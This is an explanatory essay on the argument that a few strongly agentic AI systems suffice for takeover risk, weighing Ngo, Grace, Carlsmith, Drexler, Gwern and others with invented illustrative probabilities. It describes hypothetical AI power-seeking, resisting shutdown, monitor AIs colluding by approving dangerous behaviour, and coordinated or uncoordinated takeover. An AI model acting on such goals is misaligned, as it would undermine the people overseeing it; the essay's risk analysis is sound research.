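# The reply that a few strongly agentic AI systems are enough for takeover risk

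## What are the objection and the reply?

In the literature on AI risk, takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. The usual argument for takeover risk assumes AI systems that pursue goals, plan towards them and gather power on the way. Critics object that most AI systems will pursue goals only weakly, and that such systems could do a great deal of useful work without any drive to seize power. Proponents reply that the typical system does not matter if some developers build strongly agentic ones. Strongly agentic systems plan over long periods, act without step-by-step direction and find new routes to a goal when one is blocked.

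### The premise under attack

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, laid out a much-read version of the argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Ngo starts from the observation that intelligence let humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. Machines that surpass people at these tasks, and do not want to obey them, could leave humanity only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the "second species" argument; the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the gorilla problem. It has four premises:

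1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned with ours: they will aim at outcomes that people do not want, and will trade off against human goals.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo claims only a significant chance that all this comes true if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it.

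Critics who raise the objection can accept the first premise in full. They deny the second, and without it the other two have little to work on. A system with no large-scale goals has none that could be misaligned, and no reason to take control for their sake. (People might still hand power to such a system, but that is a different worry.)

In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He expects AGI to be goal-directed because many training environments reinforce goal-directedness and because the goals learned there will sometimes generalise to a larger scope. He concedes that this reasoning may rely too much on the example of humans.

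The premise was still in dispute five years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humans will by default lose control of superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book tacitly assumes that developers have no near-term way to build superintelligent AI without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for this.

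### From the thermostat to the utility maximiser

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system reliably brings about some outcome across varied circumstances, including new ones. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, illustrates the range with a thermostat in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) An ordinary thermostat is at the low end. A more goal-directed one has a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, and the next might also control the windows intelligently. After much more refinement, the device seeks out every well-priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the local culture and building a vast mining empire.

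Grace suspects that a single spectrum is too simple, since a tendency to make oneself more consistent may be separate from already being consistent. Ngo splits goal-directedness into six abilities, each with its own spectrum: self-awareness, planning, choosing actions by their consequences, sensitivity to large-scale effects, internal unity, and flexibility when circumstances change. A system could plan very well and still be insensitive to large-scale effects. Industry definitions set a fairly low bar. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* counts a system as agentic if it can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. A system might meet that definition and still give up at the first unfamiliar obstacle.

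The utility maximiser is at the far end of Grace's range. It is an idealised agent that always takes the action with the best expected result on one fixed scale of value. If U(s) is the value of an outcome s, and P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to s, the maximiser picks the action with the largest sum of P(s | a) × U(s) over all outcomes.

Suppose a thermostat maximises its expected score, and it scores 1 if the room stays at 68 degrees and 0 if it does not. The room will stay at 68 with probability 0.99, and a private power station would raise this to 0.999. The thermostat builds the power station even if the neighbours lose their electricity, because the neighbours do not affect its score. Almost any resource would raise the probability by some small amount. Resources, influence and staying switched on are therefore instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help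 with many other goals.

Even goals that look compatible lead to conflict. Grace imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both would be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but each project might fail for lack of energy, so the two people compete for it.

No physical machine can be a true utility maximiser, because the calculation is intractable. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for any machine that pushes towards a goal without being a maximiser, and says humans are pseudo-agents at best. She adds that humans are already enough like maximisers to be alarming.

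Even a strong agent need not seize other people's resources. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together: that power would help an agent reach its goals, the stronger claim that the agent will pursue power, and the much stronger claim that it will do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has plenty of use for money, but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. His point is more about what an agent values than how hard it pursues it. A maximiser that gave enough weight to its neighbours' welfare would not take their electricity. So the argument for takeover risk requires severe misalignment as well as strong agency.

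### Weak pseudo-agents and a safe world

The objection is about systems much lower on the range, which Grace calls weak pseudo-agents. They make an outcome more likely without seeking new ways to bring it about or making themselves more consistent.

Her example is a machine that tidies a house by reflex, following a huge number of if-then rules. One rule moves the body north if it is in the hallway. Another raises the hands to the waist if they are by the legs and the body is in the kitchen. Together, the rules specify which direction each part should move in every situation. With enough well-chosen rules, the machine tidies the house fairly consistently, but it never compares two courses of action by how tidy a house each would produce.

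Suppose someone leaves a wardrobe across the hallway. A strongly agentic tidier would find another way to the kitchen, take the wardrobe apart, or prevent anyone from leaving wardrobes there again. The reflex machine follows its rule "move north" and pushes against the wardrobe, unless its designers anticipated that obstacle. It also wouldn't resist being switched off, because it has no rule about staying on and does no reasoning that could produce one.

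Some theorists think a system of this kind could become more strongly agentic. They rely on coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to make itself more like a utility maximiser. Grace thinks the house-tidier faces no such pressure, because its reflexes never lead it to think about improving itself. She also argues that an agent that does try to become coherent can fail. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it starts rating the two equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace allows that failed repairs are probably rarer than successful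 ones, but she argues that nobody has shown how fast or how reliably an incoherent system would improve.

The second premise also requires the goals to be large in scale, and Grace sees more ways for AI systems, including clever ones, to lack such goals and be harmless. For example, someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to use the game's time gathering resources for better chess later. Humans rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so there may be limited commercial reason to train AI systems that do.

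Grace then describes how the world might look if these doubts are sound. Demand is mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, the text and image generators of 2022, which transform an input in a known way and do not try to bring anything about. Companies that set out to build non-agentic systems do so easily. Nobody ever observes an incoherent AI making itself more coherent, and training never produces an agent unexpectedly. Plenty of systems are vaguely agentic, but they do not pose much of a problem. A few systems are at least as agentic as humans, but they are a small part of the economy. Grace offers this as a possibility, not a forecast. In Eric Drexler's related picture of AI services, advanced AI consists of many task-focused systems rather than one general agent.

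### The reply

Proponents of the reply focus on the few systems in Grace's picture that are at least as agentic as humans. They argue that even if most AI systems do not seek power, takeover requires only that some developers build strongly agentic systems, that some of these are misaligned, and that neither people nor weaker AI systems stop them.

Grace's remark about humans strengthens the point. If human-level agency is alarming, the world she considers safe still contains a few alarming systems, and it must be safe because their share of the economy is small. She does not explain in that passage why a small share would make it safe, though elsewhere in the essay she doubts that individual intelligence brings as much power as people suppose.

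The reply appears in many places, usually in a line or two. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals*, part of an introductory series, states it almost in full, saying that even if most AIs remain non-agentic, some people will create agents for their own reasons, perhaps to be the creator of a new species or just for the heck of it. Soares answered Grace's essay in 2022 by saying that narrow systems which do not optimise can exist but will not matter. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that the more groups build AGI, the more likely one of them is to build a system with a zealous drive for control.

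Other writers build the reply into the wording of a premise without arguing for it. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does not rely on utility maximisation. Its premise about power-seeking, as Thorstad restates it, is that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Grace, who did much to develop the objection, later stated her opponents' argument in a form that allows for it. Her 2022 outline of the case for AI risk began with the claim that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), which she wrote with Nathan Young and Josh Hart, claims that at least some superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed.

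She and her co-authors kept the objection. They point to horses, which are weakly agentic and not zealous about anything. Such horses are plausibly worth far more to people than a horse that zealously optimised for something would be. They add that if goal-directedness is a continuum, it matters how much of it a system needs before there is a problem.

Grace also answered a version of the reply in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. A host suggested that systems with long-run goals should do best in the long run, so as long as any exist, they might eventually proliferate. Grace agreed that this selection effect exists but questioned its strength. She said one might expect animals with long-term goals to be the most likely to survive, but humans select heavily for delicious animals, and cows do not have very long-term goals. This is a fair answer to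 the host, whose argument depends on strong agents spreading, but a weaker answer to the basic reply, which requires only that a few exist.

### A rival definition

In a 2022 response to Grace, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein say they think she looks for the danger in the wrong place. They define goal-directedness purely by behaviour, so a system is goal-directed if it more or less reliably brings about some objective, regardless of how it works inside or whether it maximises anything. Grace's house-tidier meets this definition. So does an oracle that only suggests plans, if the oracle and the people who carry out its plans are counted as a single system.

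Goal-directedness defined this weakly cannot by itself make a system dangerous, and Jenner and Treutlein's argument relies on how hard the objective is. They agree that a system could reliably drive a car from one place to another without posing any threat. But a system that reliably achieves an objective that all of humanity currently cannot must, almost by definition, find new and strange ways to do it. They argue that most of these ways include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

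If Jenner and Treutlein are right, a weak pseudo-agent cannot do the most ambitious work that people will want from AI, so anyone who wants that work done has a reason to build something stronger. The step from a new route to a dangerous one is the more doubtful part of their case. They believe that safe routes exist but that nobody yet knows how to keep a system to them, and they admit that they rely on intuition to judge which objectives are hard enough to be dangerous. Grace can answer that much valuable work consists of pursuing objectives people already know how to reach, and that reflexes are enough for this.

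The agency can also come from scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a loop of planning and acting. AISafety.info argues that a good planning tool easily becomes an agent when it is instructed to keep thinking of actions that make a goal more likely and to carry them out.

### What the reply depends on

It is unclear how many strongly agentic systems a takeover would need, or even how to count them, since one model (a trained system) can run as a great many instances (running copies). Grace argues that buyers often prefer something more predictable, which raises the question of whether anyone would build such systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents and proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" instead.

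If most systems stay weakly agentic, how much more agentic are the most agentic ones, and can scaffolding make a weak model equally agentic? Do strongly agentic systems pursue goals that nobody gave them? What would a few of them need to take control from billions of people?

The last uncertainty is whether many weaker systems could hold a few strong ones in check. This depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is the amount of resources a defender needs to stop an attack compared with what the attacker uses. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, expects well-behaved AGIs to fail as defenders in many scenarios, partly because this balance favours the attacker and partly because people would not trust them enough.

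## How many agentic systems does the argument need?

The claim that any given AI system will probably pursue goals is much stronger than the claim that at least one system probably will. Suppose people build 1,000 superhuman systems, and each has a 60% chance of being goal-directed. About 600 will pursue goals, but the weaker claim would be true even if only one did. Critics who expect most systems to pursue goals weakly deny the stronger claim, and the reply replaces it with the weaker one. This works only if no later step of the argument requires more than one system to pursue goals.

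### Any, some and most

Grace's 2022 outline takes the stronger claim as its first premise. The second premise is that the outcomes goal-directed superhuman systems aim for will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. The third is that if most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. Grace says the third premise is about a set of badly motivated systems "of a scale likely to occur", and the first premise determines that scale. If nearly every system is goal-directed, the set could include most advanced AI systems.

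The 2024 version from AI Impacts weakens the first premise to "at least some" systems. It also changes the third premise, which now concerns a world in which most superhuman AI systems have bad goals and no longer includes the word "goal-directed".

This small edit breaks the argument. Suppose that 5 of 100 superhuman systems are goal-directed, and that all 5 have terrible goals. The first two premises are then true, but only 5% of the superhuman systems have bad goals, so a premise about what happens when most of them do doesn't apply. The edit is probably a drafting error, since the page is marked as incomplete and its conclusion goes back to "some such systems".

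Putting "goal-directed" back repairs the logic, because 5 out of 5 goal-directed systems counts as most of them. But the third premise then becomes a much stronger claim, because it has to hold even when the other 95 systems are doing what people ask.

AI Impacts gives two ways in which superhuman AI might come to control the future, and the number of agentic systems matters more in the second. In the first, fast version, a single system destroys humanity, perhaps with technology it has designed or after rapidly improving itself. If that can happen, one system is enough. In the second, slow version, AI systems gradually gain power and resources because their intelligence gets them more than humans get on average. But if only 5 systems in 100 want power for themselves, most of what AI systems earn will not go to those 5. Grace expects much of it to go to the systems' human owners. To show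 that a few agents could gain control this way, proponents would have to show that those few gain power faster than everyone else combined.

The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* avoids the slip because Carlsmith makes no claim about what share of AI systems are agents. He considers systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. He argues that by 2070:

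1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will scale, "in aggregate", until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
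6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith expects these systems to exist alongside many other kinds that do not plan in this way, some of which may help manage the risk. So he and the critics could agree about the typical system and still disagree about the risk of takeover.

The words "in aggregate" allow for one system or many. Carlsmith compares humanity's possible future with the position of chimpanzees today, who are disempowered even though no single human or institution rules the world. He thinks the human position would be tenuous if basically all of the most capable planning systems were seeking power in misaligned ways, and if those systems drove most scientific and economic growth. They could be a tiny fraction of all AI systems, but they would be most of the top systems, which is a good deal more than "some".

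### The conditions

The repaired argument needs at least one AI system that meets five conditions:

1. It is agentic enough to plan for power and carry the plan through.
2. It is misaligned, and badly enough to prefer a world that people no longer control.
3. It is capable enough for takeover to be within its reach.
4. It is placed to act, with whatever access, money, computing power or trust it needs to begin.
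5. Neither people nor other AI systems stop it.

The third and fifth conditions are hard to separate because, as Carlsmith notes, success depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on the system's capability. A system that could overpower the world of 2021 might fail against better defences.

A single system has to meet all five conditions, unless several systems combine to meet them. A world could contain a hobbyist's relentless agent running on a weak model, a highly capable laboratory model that only answers questions, and a trading system that controls billions of dollars but has no plans beyond the end of the day. Strong agency, high capability and a good position to act would all exist in this world, but no system would have all three. This weakens the casual form of the reply, that someone will build an agent just for the heck of it. That claim gives good reason to expect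 some system to meet the first condition, but little reason to expect a frontier system to meet it, because people who build things for the heck of it rarely have the most computing power.

Carlsmith says that as more groups become able to build planning systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is overconfident or unusually willing to take risks. Groups that spend less on safety might also improve their systems faster, which would leave the least careful groups with the most powerful AI. But he adds that more socially responsible groups tend to have more access to resources and talent.

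The fourth condition gets less attention than the others. Grace points out that much of a person's power comes from their place in society, such as whether they have a job, whether people listen to them, and whether they are a citizen or the president. People can decline to give an AI system any of these. Carlsmith doubts they would keep declining. He imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans, which will design vaccines or win elections for anyone who gives them the right rewards. The chimpanzees don't care about helping people, and would seize power if that got them more food and entertainment. Carlsmith thinks some people would use them anyway in a pandemic or a Senate race, which would put pressure on their rivals to do the same.

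This story is plausible for very useful systems, but less so for strong agents that nobody much wants. If the critics are right about demand, the reply relies on those unwanted agents.

### How much agency is enough?

Humans show that an agent can be dangerous without being close to a utility maximiser, though some readers of the classic arguments conclude otherwise. AI Impacts cites the Allais paradox as evidence that people are inconsistent. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that offers an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. A utility maximiser could not have both preferences, because each choice is about whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Within each choice, the outcome in the other 89% of cases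 is the same for both options.

People with preferences like these have still driven many species to extinction, and may have helped to wipe out the Neanderthals, so a species can displace others without maximising anything.

Human history is much weaker evidence that a few agents could take over. Humans displaced other species as whole populations, over thousands of years, using knowledge passed down by earlier generations, and mostly without trying to. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that a lone, uneducated human would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The human example fits the slow version of takeover, with very many agents, better than it fits the reply.

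Carlsmith (2021) sets a fairly low standard for how agentic a system must be. His model case is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system counts as an agentic planner if it behaves enough like this for the same kind of prediction to work. Its objectives need not be simple, constant or long-term, and it need not plan all the time. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, qualifies. It is harmless because it models only the game of Go, so it cannot represent how power over people would be useful.

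In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith sets out stricter requirements. The system's plans must drive its behaviour, and it must stick to them. A person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't would fail this test. The plans it considers must include some that involve going rogue. It must also care at least a little about results in the real world, over a period long enough to gain power and use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would be useful.

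Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already meet several of these requirements, at least weakly. He is less sure that they consider rogue plans or care about outcomes over a long enough period. He sees no strong commercial case for systems with unlimited time horizons, although a customer might well want help growing a company over five years.

In her essay, Grace imagines an AI system that falls between the two standards. It tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It makes strategic plans and forecasts business dynamics, so it is clearly an agentic planner by the 2021 standard. But it does not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't give it that kind of behaviour. It doesn't meet the 2025 standard, since the rogue plans never come up. If most commercial agents turn out like this, the world could have many capable planners but few or no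 systems that meet the first condition.

How much agency is dangerous also depends on the opportunity. Carlsmith compares an AI system with an employee who is deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, her qualms about stealing, her chance of success, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her job. If she were certain to get away with it, the penalty for getting caught would no longer affect her decision. If there were also many ways to do it, she could probably find one that didn't trouble her conscience, and even a mild preference for the money might be enough to make her go ahead.

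The same goes for an AI system that could take over the world easily and in many different ways. A slight preference for more power could be enough to make it try. A system with poor odds would need strong ambition, patience and steady execution before it tried. This supports Grace's complaint that nobody knows how agentic a system must be to be dangerous. A rock is safe and a utility maximiser probably isn't, but where danger begins between them depends partly on how vulnerable the world is when the system arrives.

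### One system or several?

The reply is strongest if one system is enough. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that a single AI system might outmanoeuvre a human world, but does not think this is the most likely scenario.

Carlsmith's 2025 essay distinguishes takeover by one AI system from two kinds of takeover by several. In a coordinated takeover, the systems work together. For example, one assigned to monitor another might approve behaviour it knows to be dangerous. In an uncoordinated takeover, they go rogue separately. For example, company A's best model goes rogue, people turn to company B's model for help, and then that model also goes rogue for its own reasons.

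Both kinds of joint takeover need more explanation than takeover by one system. Proponents have to explain why all the relevant systems are misaligned, rather than just one. For a coordinated takeover, they must also explain why systems with different goals would cooperate, since each would have to share what they gain. For an uncoordinated takeover, they must explain why the failures happen close together, because otherwise people could deal with them one at a time. If takeover needs many misaligned agents, the critics' view that strong agents will be rare becomes relevant again.

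Copying makes a small starting number of agentic systems less of a problem for the reply. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also describe the worry as being about "some AI systems". They point out that software is cheap to copy, so the population of capable AIs could grow quickly, and if the copies cooperated they might seize power through numbers alone.

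Carlsmith counts each copy as a separate AI, but he thinks that copies of one model will usually be aligned or misaligned together. That would explain why they are all misaligned, but they still might not cooperate, since each copy might want power for itself. The "few" in the reply is best understood as a few models, which may run as a great many instances if their makers, or the models themselves, can get enough computing power.

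### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented, and only illustrate the logic. Suppose that 200 independent projects could each build a strongly agentic system, and that each has a 1% chance of doing so. The chance that a given project does not is 0.99, and the chance that none of the 200 does is 0.99^200. The chance that at least one does is therefore

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87.

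So even if a critic is right that each project is 99% likely not to build strong agents, there could still be an 87% chance that somebody builds one. But this assumes that the projects are independent. If they all decide for the same reasons, so that either all of them build strong agents or none does, the chance is only 1%.

Now suppose that strong agents, if they appear, have a 0.3 chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that containment has a 0.1 chance of failing if they are. The chance of takeover is then 0.87 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 2.6%. This assumes that the agents are capable enough and well enough placed to take over. If each of those conditions had a one-half chance of holding, the chance of takeover would fall to about 0.65%.

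Adding more projects can raise the 2.6% to at most 3%, because the first factor cannot exceed 1. Halving each project's chance of building a strong agent reduces the total only to 1.9%, whereas halving the chance that containment fails reduces it to 1.3%. With the reply, the argument therefore depends mainly on the later conditions. The reply gives no reason to think that strong agents would be misaligned, or that people would fail to contain them.

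The 3% limit also depends on the assumption that misalignment and containment each go right or wrong once, for all agents together. The outcomes might instead be independent for each agent. Each project would then have a 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0003 chance of causing a takeover, and the chance that at least one of the 200 does so would be 1 − 0.9997^200, or about 5.8%. With 2,000 projects it would be about 45%.

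| Which outcomes are independent across projects | Chance of takeover, 200 projects | Chance of takeover, 2,000 projects |
|---|---|---|
| None of them | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Only whether a project builds a strong agent | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Building, misalignment and failed containment | 5.8% | 45% |

The truth is probably between these rows. Carlsmith's report gives one reason for outcomes to be correlated, which is that if making a planning system safe turns out to be easy, it will be easy for everyone. His later essay adds that some correlation plausibly persists across different generations of AI, and across companies that use similar training techniques. Two thousand projects that share methods therefore amount to far fewer than two thousand independent trials. Shared methods could make all the agents safe or all of them dangerous.

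It also matters which projects we count. If only five could build a system capable enough to threaten anyone, the same 1% chance gives less than a 5% chance of at least one strong agent. (For companies that are already trying to build agents, of course, 1% would be far too low.)

Carlsmith's own estimates offer a less artificial check. He gave his six premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and they multiply to about 5.1%. The critics' objection bears mainly on the 80%, which is for the premise that there will be strong incentives to build planning systems. If the reply succeeded so completely that this premise no longer mattered, the 80% would become 100% and the total would rise to 6.4%. Even this is probably too generous, because Carlsmith thinks that without strong incentives it would be harder for a misaligned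 system to look attractive enough to deploy. The reply would raise the total by much more for someone who started out much more doubtful about the incentives.

Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on these numbers. Low and high guesses for each premise gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He also listed ways that multiplying the probabilities can mislead. People may set the later probabilities too low because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and an argument with more premises tends to produce a smaller number. The conclusion could also be true when some premises are false, and one of his examples is somebody building a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. This example is very close to the reply, but he added only a percentage point or two for all such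 cases together.

### Ten times as dangerous

Ngo made a simpler comparison in 2019, while discussing Drexler's picture of AI services. He argued that if agents are ten times as dangerous as services, and the chance that people eventually build them is more than 10%, agents are the bigger threat.

Let d be the chance that services cause a catastrophe, and q the chance that people build agents. If agents, once built, would be ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the risk from them is q × 10d, which is greater than d whenever q is greater than 0.1. If they would be r times as likely, the threshold is 1/r. So a person can think that people will probably never build agents and still be right to worry more about agents than about services.

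The factor of ten in this comparison is Ngo's supposition, not a measurement. The calculation also treats services as certain to arrive, and it ranks the two risks without showing that either is large. If services had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, agents would have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and they could be the bigger threat even though both risks were small.

Most importantly, the argument requires the factor of ten to stay the same when services come first. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted Ngo's arithmetic but not its implications. He argued that with enough time, people could use AI services to build global systems that control any later agents, much as governments control most people today. If this made agents only four times as dangerous as services, the threshold would rise from 10% to 25%. Ngo thought it unlikely that the services would be powerful enough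 and global coordination good enough for this. Shah himself guessed the chance was something like 5%, and called the number completely made up.

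## Would anyone build strongly agentic systems?

The reply depends on somebody building a strongly agentic system. Grace and Drexler both give economic reasons to expect little demand for one. They accept that strong agency has uses, but think a less agentic system will usually do the same work with less trouble.

### Why buyers might settle for less

Grace starts from her opponents' premise that a utility maximiser with slightly wrong goals would be catastrophic. If they are right, a weaker version should cause smaller disasters, because its owner can't specify its goals exactly either. An agent told to cut a firm's delivery costs might cancel the slow routes that the firm's best customers depend on. Buyers would then stop at the level where the side effects of more agency would outweigh the gains, and Grace sees no reason to expect that level to be very high. As minor evidence, she points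 out that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Suppose a firm can choose between three systems, with these yearly gains and losses in thousands of dollars. (The figures are invented.)

| Level of agency | Gain to the owner | Harm to the owner | Harm to others | Owner's net gain | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
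| Low | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Moderate | 100 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| High | 130 | 90 | 300 | 40 | −260 |

The owner picks the moderately agentic system, though the low-agency one would be best for society as a whole. Grace concedes that the market will probably produce more agency than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the owner.

The owner's choice also depends on knowing how much harm each system would do. An owner who expects only a third of that harm would estimate the net gain at about 93 for the moderate system and 100 for the high one, and would buy the high one. A few mistakes like this are compatible with Grace's argument, which is about buyers in general, but they are enough for the reply.

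Strongly agentic systems are also hard to trust, because nobody understands AI systems well enough to be sure what they value or how they will behave in a given case. A slightly misaligned system is worth less because it does the job less well, and even a perfectly aligned one is worth less if the buyer can't tell that it is aligned. If a buyer thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that a system will do $1 million of damage, the system is worth $50,000 less to that buyer, even if it is harmless. Grace expects people to give the job to humans using less goal-directed software when trust matters and agents are not far better.

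Grace also doubts that agents will be hugely better than people, because the fair comparison is with a person who has good tools. An AI agent that made pictures would easily outpace an artist from 2015, but its lead over an artist in late 2022, who could use an image generator, might be very small. Agents might still have some advantages, because there may be no equivalent tool and because an agent can fit each step of a job to the final goal. Using an ability of one's own mind is also smoother than operating a tool, but this matters mainly for brief tasks. People who are quick at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but anyone making a large financial decision has time to use a calculator. She therefore imagines a world where agents are well ahead in rapidly changing situations, while people with tools do most advanced science.

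### Drexler's case for services

Drexler (2019) makes the broader claim in *Reframing Superintelligence* that general agents offer "no compelling value". He defines these as single, self-improving systems that have open-ended abilities and pursue goals in the world. He argues that people value AI for services such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service requires every ability. Meeting the demand for new services does require a general ability to develop them, but AI development is itself a collection of tasks, including design, testing and upgrades, that task-focused systems can also do. A large enough pool of services could then do everything that a general agent could.

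Developers who could build a self-improving agent could use the same technology to speed up ordinary AI research. Drexler sees no practical reason to put that process inside one opaque system. With separate components, engineers can test each part, reuse the reliable ones, limit the information each receives, and have one system look for faults in another's proposal. They would lose much of this if they put everything into one agent.

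Drexler also rejects the idea that optimising a system harder makes it more likely to get out of control. For a bounded task, optimisation cuts out wasted effort, so a well-optimised component has "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument is reassuring only if the task is bounded. He says that people may build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and that these would present particularly difficult problems.

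In his economic argument, Drexler denied only that military and economic competition call for general agents. He expected scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions to encourage people to try to build them anyway. At the end of the section on "no compelling value", he says that so many people want to realise the dream of AGI that it will probably "be realized unless actively prevented". So in 2019 he already agreed with the people who make the reply that someone would probably build such agents.

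### Can services compete?

In his 2019 response to Drexler, Ngo doubted that services would combine well enough to rival a unified agent. He argued that making each service less powerful makes it easier to ensure that each is safe on its own, but harder to combine them into a competitive system.

Ngo's example was a chief executive, who may have to expand into new countries, influence politics, or decide what to do when a hurricane hits a factory. Almost all of this is mental work, so he thought advising a chief executive would be about as hard as being one. A service that did it well would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to plan for unusual situations, so it would be hard to distinguish from an agent.

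Shah expected people to stay in charge of nearly all important decisions for a long time. He compared this to how he uses Google Maps, where he almost always follows the directions but checks that they don't send him down a closed road. The AI adviser would do most of the thinking, so the human check wouldn't have to slow things down much. Ngo replied that the AI would then be the chief executive in practice, and the humans would be like a board of directors.

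Both of them thought that much depended on how well large tasks split into smaller ones. If the work of running a company divides into parts that barely affect each other, narrow services can handle the parts and a person can combine the results. If every part depends on all the others, a system that works on the whole problem at once will have an advantage, and firms that use one will put competitive pressure on firms that don't.

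### The slow human in the loop

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI agents would be more commercially successful and more intelligent than "tool" AIs, which only give people information to review and act on.

The commercial argument is that companies gain more from removing humans from a process as AI improves. It rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up one step speeds up the whole process. Suppose a task takes a machine nine hours and a human checker one hour. Removing the human saves only a tenth of the time. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the task takes 1.9 hours with the human and 0.9 without, so removing the human more than doubles the speed. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, removing the human makes the process about twelve times faster.

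At some point the person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, even ones as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

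Gwern thinks people never really wanted advice. A driver, for example, would rather arrive without driving than get an excellent route from Google Maps.

This is a good argument for taking people out of fast, repetitive decisions, but strong agency involves more than acting without human approval. High-frequency trading, one of Gwern's main examples, is far too fast for people to approve each trade. But the firm can choose the strategy and finish all the training before it switches the program on. The program can then trade autonomously by reacting to patterns in prices, with no goals or plans beyond its next order. Where plans do cover years, human checking adds little delay. A week spent reviewing a ten-year investment adds about 0.2% to the time.

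### Learning by acting

Second, Gwern argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. An agent can always imitate a tool by only answering. So with enough experience to learn when acting helps, the agent should do at least as well as the tool on every task, and better on tasks where acting helps.

Choosing what to learn from is one such action. Suppose a system must find the dividing point on a line from 0 to 1, where every number below the point is labelled "no" and every number above it is labelled "yes". If the system receives labelled numbers at random, it needs roughly 1,000 of them to locate the point to within 0.001. If it can choose which numbers to have labelled, it can request the label of the middle number, which shows which half contains the point, then do the same with that half, and so on. Each label halves the remaining interval, so ten are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024.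 In general, the number of labels needed falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the allowed error.

Gwern extends the point to choosing how long to compute, which experiments to run and how to design the next system. A robot that only studies random arm movements may never see a successful grip, but one that tries its best guess and learns from the result can gradually improve. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human players. It then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that no human game had contained.

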